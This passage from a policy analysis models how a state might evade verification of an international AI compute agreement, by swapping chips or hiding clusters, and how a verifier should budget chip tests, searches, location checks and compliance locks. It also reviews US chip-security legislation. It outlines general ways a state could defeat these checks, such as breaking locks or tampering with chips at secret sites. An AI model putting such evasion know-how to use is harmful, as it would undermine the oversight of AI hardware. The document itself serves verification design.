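Hiding a cluster can also reduce its value. Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 150 megawatts, around 625 times as much as the second capsule in Microsoft's Project Natick, which ran on the seabed from 2018 to 2020. Power and cooling look feasible, but technicians couldn't enter a sealed capsule to repair the network. The state would need a lot of spare equipment and would have to accept severe delays. If those delays cut the value of the computing to $15 billion, the cluster's payoff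 at a 30% chance of detection would fall from $2 billion to −$1.5 billion.

### When the state isn't rational or unified

A state acts on its own estimate of the chance of detection, which may be wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could publish some of its methods and keep others secret, so that a cheater has to worry about unknown checks as well as known ones.

Leaders may also misjudge what the computing is worth. In Gan's main example, the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause and 20% if one secretly advances. A government that ignored this added danger would overestimate *V* on either route.

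The people who choose the route may not represent the whole state. A chip company could alter its products and an army could build a secret site, each without comparing the two routes. They might also expect the rest of the country to bear most of the penalty. If the people in charge of a cluster expected detection to cost them only $5 billion, they would find the cluster worthwhile up to a 68% chance of detection, compared with 34% when *L* is $30 billion.

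Inspectors would then have to find out whether the government was involved. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and governments to report violations they discover. A government should normally notice a violation on its territory before an international verifier does, so failing to report one could be a sign of complicity.

### When the verifier adapts

The model treats the chances of detection as fixed, but the verifier can change them. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) surveys inspection games, which researchers developed partly to study arms control during the Cold War. These games typically have an equilibrium in which the players randomize their choices, because an opponent could easily exploit a predictable one. In the worked example, the state is indifferent between the routes when the verifier is six percentage points more likely to catch a cluster than substituted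 chips. The state prefers substitution if the gap is larger and a cluster if it is smaller.

Some inspection games include false alarms, which make compliance less attractive. If an honest state had a 5% chance of losing $30 billion to a false alarm, complying would cost it $1.5 billion on average. An undeclared cluster would then be better than complying if the chance of detection were below 37%, compared with 34% without false alarms.

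A verifier can also influence the state's choice by committing to a plan. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds that, in a game that ends when the inspector discovers a violation, the inspector does better by committing to a strategy in advance. For an AI agreement, the verifier could announce how many chip tests and site searches it will carry out but keep their times and places secret.

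## How to divide verification effort between chips, facilities and the supply chain

A verifier has to plan for substituted chips and undeclared clusters at the same time, because a cheater responds to the checks it expects to face. This is true even though nuclear history might seem a reason to spend most of the budget looking for undeclared clusters.

### Balancing the two checks

Suppose both routes cost the state the same and yield equally useful computing. Under the payoff formula used earlier, the state then picks the route with the lower chance of detection. Assume that the verifier's existing checks would catch 60% of substitution schemes and 30% of undeclared clusters. Assume also that each extra $100 million spent on chip tests cuts the remaining chance that a substitution scheme escapes detection by 33%, and that each extra $100 million spent on searching for undeclared clusters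 cuts their remaining chance by 18%.

If the verifier spends *x* hundred million dollars on chip tests and *y* hundred million on the search, the state's chances of escape are

substitution: 0.4 × e^(−0.4*x*)

undeclared cluster: 0.7 × e^(−0.2*y*)

The state will use whichever route gives it the better chance, so the verifier has to bring down the larger of the two numbers. At first that means spending only on the search. Better chip tests would make no difference, because the state would build a cluster anyway. The two routes become equally risky, with a 60% chance of detection on each, when

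*y* = ln(0.7 ÷ 0.4) ÷ 0.2 = 2.8

or $280 million. From then on the verifier has to improve both checks together. The search responds half as well to money, so it needs $2 for every $1 that goes to chip tests.

The table shows what a budget of $600 million would achieve.

| How the verifier spends $600 million | Chance of catching substitution | Chance of catching a cluster | Chance that a careful cheater escapes |
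|---|---|---|---|
| All on chip tests | 96% | 30% | 70% |
| All on the search | 60% | 79% | 40% |
| Half on each | 88% | 62% | 38% |
| $107 million on tests, $493 million on the search | 74% | 74% | 26% |

A verifier that expected undeclared clusters and spent its whole budget looking for them would do slightly worse than one that split the budget evenly without considering how the state might cheat. The last $320 million would be wasted because the state would already have switched to substituting chips.

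*Inspection and crime prevention* surveys inspection games, models that use a similar balance when an inspector can't divide its effort so finely. Suppose one team can spend each month either testing chips or visiting suspect sites. A month of tests would catch a substitution scheme half the time, and a month of visits would catch an undeclared cluster a quarter of the time. If the team chooses at random each month, testing chips with probability one-third and visiting sites with probability two-thirds, it has a one-in-six chance of catching either kind of cheating. Any other odds would make one kind less likely to be caught than the other.

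When one way of cheating costs more than the other, the verifier should equalise the cheater's payoffs from the two, not the chances of detection. In the earlier example, the verifier had to be six percentage points more likely to catch an undeclared cluster than substituted chips. From the starting point here, the verifier would have to spend about $360 million on searches to reach that gap.

The verifier can also stop spending once the chance of detection is high enough to deter cheating. With the payoffs in that example, a state would give up on a cluster at a 34% chance of detection, which would take only $29 million more. But a state that valued the computing at $100 billion wouldn't give up until the chance reached about 75%, slightly more than the best split of $600 million achieves. Since the verifier won't know how much a state values the computing, it can't be sure when to stop.

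### Tracking chips or searching for data centres

Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centres, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable. They argue that the chip supply chain is narrow, that split-up clusters are hard to find, and that chips are closer than data centres to the AI work an agreement regulates. They would locate each chip once, either at the factory or through declarations and inspections, and then keep monitoring it.

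Inspectors could start by counting chips and installing cameras, without waiting for new technology, but they would need access that governments may be reluctant to give. Scher and Thiergart suggest that concentrating AI chips in fewer countries, for instance through export controls, would reduce the number of governments that have to agree.

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals by purpose and found that most attention goes to controlling chips already under monitoring, and less to tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They regard hidden capacity as decisive, because a verifier that can't find it monitors only the computing that states choose to show. But they don't conclude that research should concentrate on hidden capacity, since progress there may be harder than on the other problems.

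These two views can both be right if there is a limit to what the search can find. Suppose the verifier could never find more than half of undeclared clusters, however much it spent. In the example, it would reach that limit after spending $168 million. More searching would then achieve nothing, and neither would better chip tests, because the current tests already catch 60% of substitution schemes. The search would still be the weakest check, but the verifier would need another way to strengthen its defences against clusters.

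Tracking custody of chips through the supply chain could make them harder to obtain for an undeclared cluster. If custody records exposed half of all attempts to divert chips, independently of the search for the cluster, the state's chance of avoiding detection with a cluster would fall from 70% to 35%. Substituting chips would then be the safer way to cheat, and spending money on chip tests would start to reduce the state's best chance of avoiding detection.

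That supports Scher and Thiergart's preference for chips made after tracking begins, but it doesn't help with existing chips that have no reliable record. For those, the verifier depends much more on searching, which gets harder as the compute threshold falls. If smaller sites halved the effect of each dollar, getting the search to match the chip tests would cost $560 million instead of $280 million. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a lower threshold makes violations feasible for more actors, which raises the cost of every kind of enforcement.

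Baker and colleagues put more weight on redundancy. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, which combine security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and sources such as whistleblowers. The case for redundancy is strongest when the verifier doesn't know how good its checks are. Suppose the chip tests would catch only 20% of substitution schemes at the start, not 60%, because the state has found a flaw that nobody else knows about. The split of effort that looked best would then let a cheater escape 52% of the time, compared with 38% for an even split, whichever estimate was right.

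A verifier can be more confident in a count of chips at a factory than in a security feature that a state has been attacking in private. It should therefore put somewhat more effort into chip assurance than its best estimates alone would justify, in case the security feature has an unknown flaw.

### Measures that work against both routes

Some measures make both routes riskier, so the state can't avoid them by switching from one to the other. Suppose a whistleblower programme had a 30% chance of exposing either kind of scheme, independently of the other checks. At the starting point in the example, it would raise the chance of catching a cluster from 30% to 51%. Achieving that with the search alone would cost $178 million. Once the two routes were equally risky, matching the programme's effect on both would cost $267 million. Shared measures are therefore worth more to a verifier that has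 already balanced its checks.

Several of these measures depend on the chips themselves.

| Measure | Dummies and diverted chips | Modified chips in declared racks | Cluster of chips never declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of custody | Narrows down when and where a chip disappeared | Little help after delivery | Works for chips made after tracking begins |
| Identity key inside each chip | Exposes a stand-in that lacks a valid key | Little help if the key is intact | Can link a seized chip to its last recorded owner |
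| Location checks | Reveal a moved chip, or one that stops answering | No help, because the chip is where it should be | No help if the chips were never registered |
| Compliance locks | Stop diverted chips when their permission expires | Force the state to defeat the lock or deceive it | Stop the chips unless the state breaks the locks; older chips have none |

Custody records need to be tied to an identifier on each chip, and a key fused into the chip is much harder to move than the stickers in the Supermicro case. If inspectors later find a cluster and seize one of its chips, they can use the key to look up who last held the chip and check what else that owner received.

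### How far location checks can see

A location check measures how quickly a chip responds. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs with its private key and returns. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would rule out mainland China.

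An owner can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer, because the reply can't arrive sooner than physics allows. That limit holds only while the chip's key stays secret.

Compute agreements may require this method to locate chips more precisely than export controls do. An export official wants to know whether a chip has left the country that was supposed to receive it, while a verifier inspecting a state may need to know which building the chip is in. Each millisecond that the chip and network add to the reply widens the search area by 150 kilometres, and a hidden cluster could be across the street from a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart note that such checks may reveal only a chip's general location, which they count as an advantage because states want to keep sensitive sites secret.

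Inspectors also need to investigate chips that don't reply. If 2% of a fleet of 500,000 chips were normally offline for repair or storage, those 10,000 chips would be enough for the cluster in the earlier examples. Inspectors would have to visit a random sample of the unresponsive chips and have them switched on.

### Compliance-locked chips and the security they depend on

Offline licensing is one design for compliance-locked chips. The firmware lets a chip run only while it holds a valid licence signed by an authority. The owner can load the licence by hand, so the chip doesn't have to be online. Koopmanschap and Barten found offline licensing in three of the eight proposals and some form of kill switch in four.

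Short licences would make diverted chips much less useful. Running 10,000 chips for half a year provides about 1.8 million chip-days. If each chip stopped working 30 days after leaving its declared site, the state would have to divert about 61,000 chips to get the same computing, and hide six times as many gaps in the declared inventory.

The state could instead break the lock. Locks therefore make chip-level assurance more important, because one security flaw could help a cheater both substitute chips and run an undeclared cluster.

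If the state has a 30% chance of breaking the lock, its chance of success in the example would fall from 70% to 21% with a cluster and from 40% to 12% with modified chips. A working attack on the lock would restore both chances to their original values, so the verifier could no longer treat the two routes as independent.

Locks are also easier to attack in a hidden cluster. A modified chip in a declared rack has to look normal when inspectors test it, but no inspector will see a chip at a secret site. Technicians there could drill into the package, attach wires or replace parts, as long as the chip still ran. The lock would have to withstand this without inspections to back it up. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee described earlier is meant to do this with an enclosure that destroys the chip when it senses tampering. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test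 one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips, but a verifier could fit it only to chips it had found.

Whoever signs the licences would have great power over other countries' AI. A government may refuse to rely on chips that a rival could switch off, and anyone who stole the signing key could unlock them all. Requiring signatures from several parties would make theft harder but also let each of them block a renewal.

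### US rules and industry tools in late 2026

The Chip Security Act, a US bill from May 2025 aimed at smuggling, would put some of these measures in place. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

Under that version, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a security mechanism for AI data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a periodic audit at the buyer's site, a trusted company's statement that all its chips are accounted for, or a location check using a server at a known place. The department could accept other methods and vary its requirements by country.

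The text doesn't direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It doesn't cover chips inside the United States, so an agreement that opened American data centres to inspection would need other rules for them. It also excludes ordinary server processors, although an altered one could send unrecorded work to genuine AI chips.

One provision would be especially useful to a future verifier because it would require the department, within two years, to assess possible improvements and estimate what it would cost someone to defeat them on a large scale. That estimate would help in comparing the two routes, since nobody has published a good figure for the cost of modifying a fleet of chips.

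In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the committee's version calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random. Rehman also notes that the deadline for basic mechanisms went from 180 days in the 2025 bill to a year, and that better ones might not become mandatory until about four years after the bill passes. The objection about inspections is sound, though the department could still choose to make them random.

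Huizenga's text is weaker in at least one respect than the committee version that Rehman quotes. The committee's version required the final rule to make companies report chips whose location they couldn't confirm, while Huizenga's only allows the rule to do so. Both versions allow but don't require the department to keep a register of each exported chip's location and user. Rehman argues that the register should be mandatory because it could help verify a later treaty. The register might be the most valuable part of the bill for a verifier checking a state's first declaration.

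The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mostly for ten extra staff. It estimates that companies that don't need an export licence, but would have to supply information, would spend less than $214 million a year. It doesn't count the cost of building the mechanisms for licensed exports, because it treats those as a condition of the licence.

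Industry has sent mixed signals about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview with Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

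Nvidia announced a related tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Under an agreement, the customer might be cheating, so the verifier would need reports the customer couldn't edit. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. The licence would be checked before a chip could connect, which would come close to a compliance lock.

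The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December. In November it was one of three chip bills being considered for the defence package. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a set of chip restrictions for the package on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that three export-control bills had needed only Scott's approval to be included in the package, and that Congress expected to release the text within days.

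Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese government had already objected in July to adding export controls to the defence bill. A tracking system that one country designs to keep chips from another would be an awkward basis for an agreement between them. Both countries would need to be able to inspect its software and servers.

### Priorities at each stage

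The best use of a verifier's money changes as an agreement matures. The costs below are rough, and several depend on assumptions explained after the table.

| Stage | Spend first on | Rough cost | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an agreement | A register of chips, and research that takes years | $12 million over six years for US staff, plus the research | Chips already sold, and chips outside the register |
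| When states join | Counting existing chips, searching for hidden ones and watching factories | $180 million a year for factory monitors; up to $66 million for site visits | Small or disguised clusters |
| Once custody is reliable | Chip tests, power meters and network devices | $3 million to $132 million in destroyed chips, plus instruments | Hidden work too small to measure, and unknown flaws |
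| Once most chips have locks | Attacking the locks before a cheater does | Up to $15 billion if a fleet needs replacing | Older chips without locks |

Before an agreement, the first task is to build the chip register, because each resale makes a chip's history harder to reconstruct. Scher and Thiergart list other work that has to start early, including developing secure processors for AI chips and building data centres that both sides trust to re-run declared work. Most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, although inspectors with enough access could often substitute for missing technology.

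When a state joins, the verifier should put most of its effort into the initial count, because mistakes made then will persist. If a state left 300,000 chips undeclared and 60,000 of them wore out each year, it would still have 60,000 after four years. Koopmanschap and Barten would search only when a state joins, but a verifier that may have missed chips then should keep searching until those chips would have worn out.

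The cost of factory monitors is based on 20 facilities with 30 people each, as at the missile plants, at $300,000 per person. The cost of site visits is based on 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, the highest estimate of their number, at $50,000 a visit. Random benchmarks at declared sites need little equipment and should also begin at this stage.

As custody improves and the risk shifts to substitution, more of the verification budget should go to detecting substituted chips. The range for destroyed chips comes from the earlier examples, in which inspectors took apart 100 to 4,400 H100s.

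Limits on network speed could reduce the burden at this stage. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into sets of, say, 128, with fast links inside each set and an outside connection just fast enough for a model's text answers. Even if a state could hide a fifth of each chip's time, one set of H100s could do at most about 4 × 10²³ FLOP of secret work in half a year, which is below the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban a training run. But Rahman's simulations suggest that sites could train together over connections of 100 megabits per second, so the limit would have to be much lower than that to prevent the sets from training a model together.

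If the chips had locks, the verifier would gain more from paying skilled outsiders to attack them than from another round of site searches, because one flaw could allow both chip substitution and undeclared clusters. If the flaw could not be repaired, replacing a fleet of 500,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $15 billion. The verifier could keep the old chips running under power meters and inspectors in the meantime, but these measures would not cover any chips already moved to a hidden cluster.

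No single timetable would suit every state. A state that joins late or has its own chip factories may need an intensive search while other members have moved on to chip tests. The verifier could set a separate budget for each country using acquisition path analysis, a method nuclear inspectors use. It could then revise that budget when a new attack, a missing shipment or a lower compute threshold changed the easiest way to cheat.
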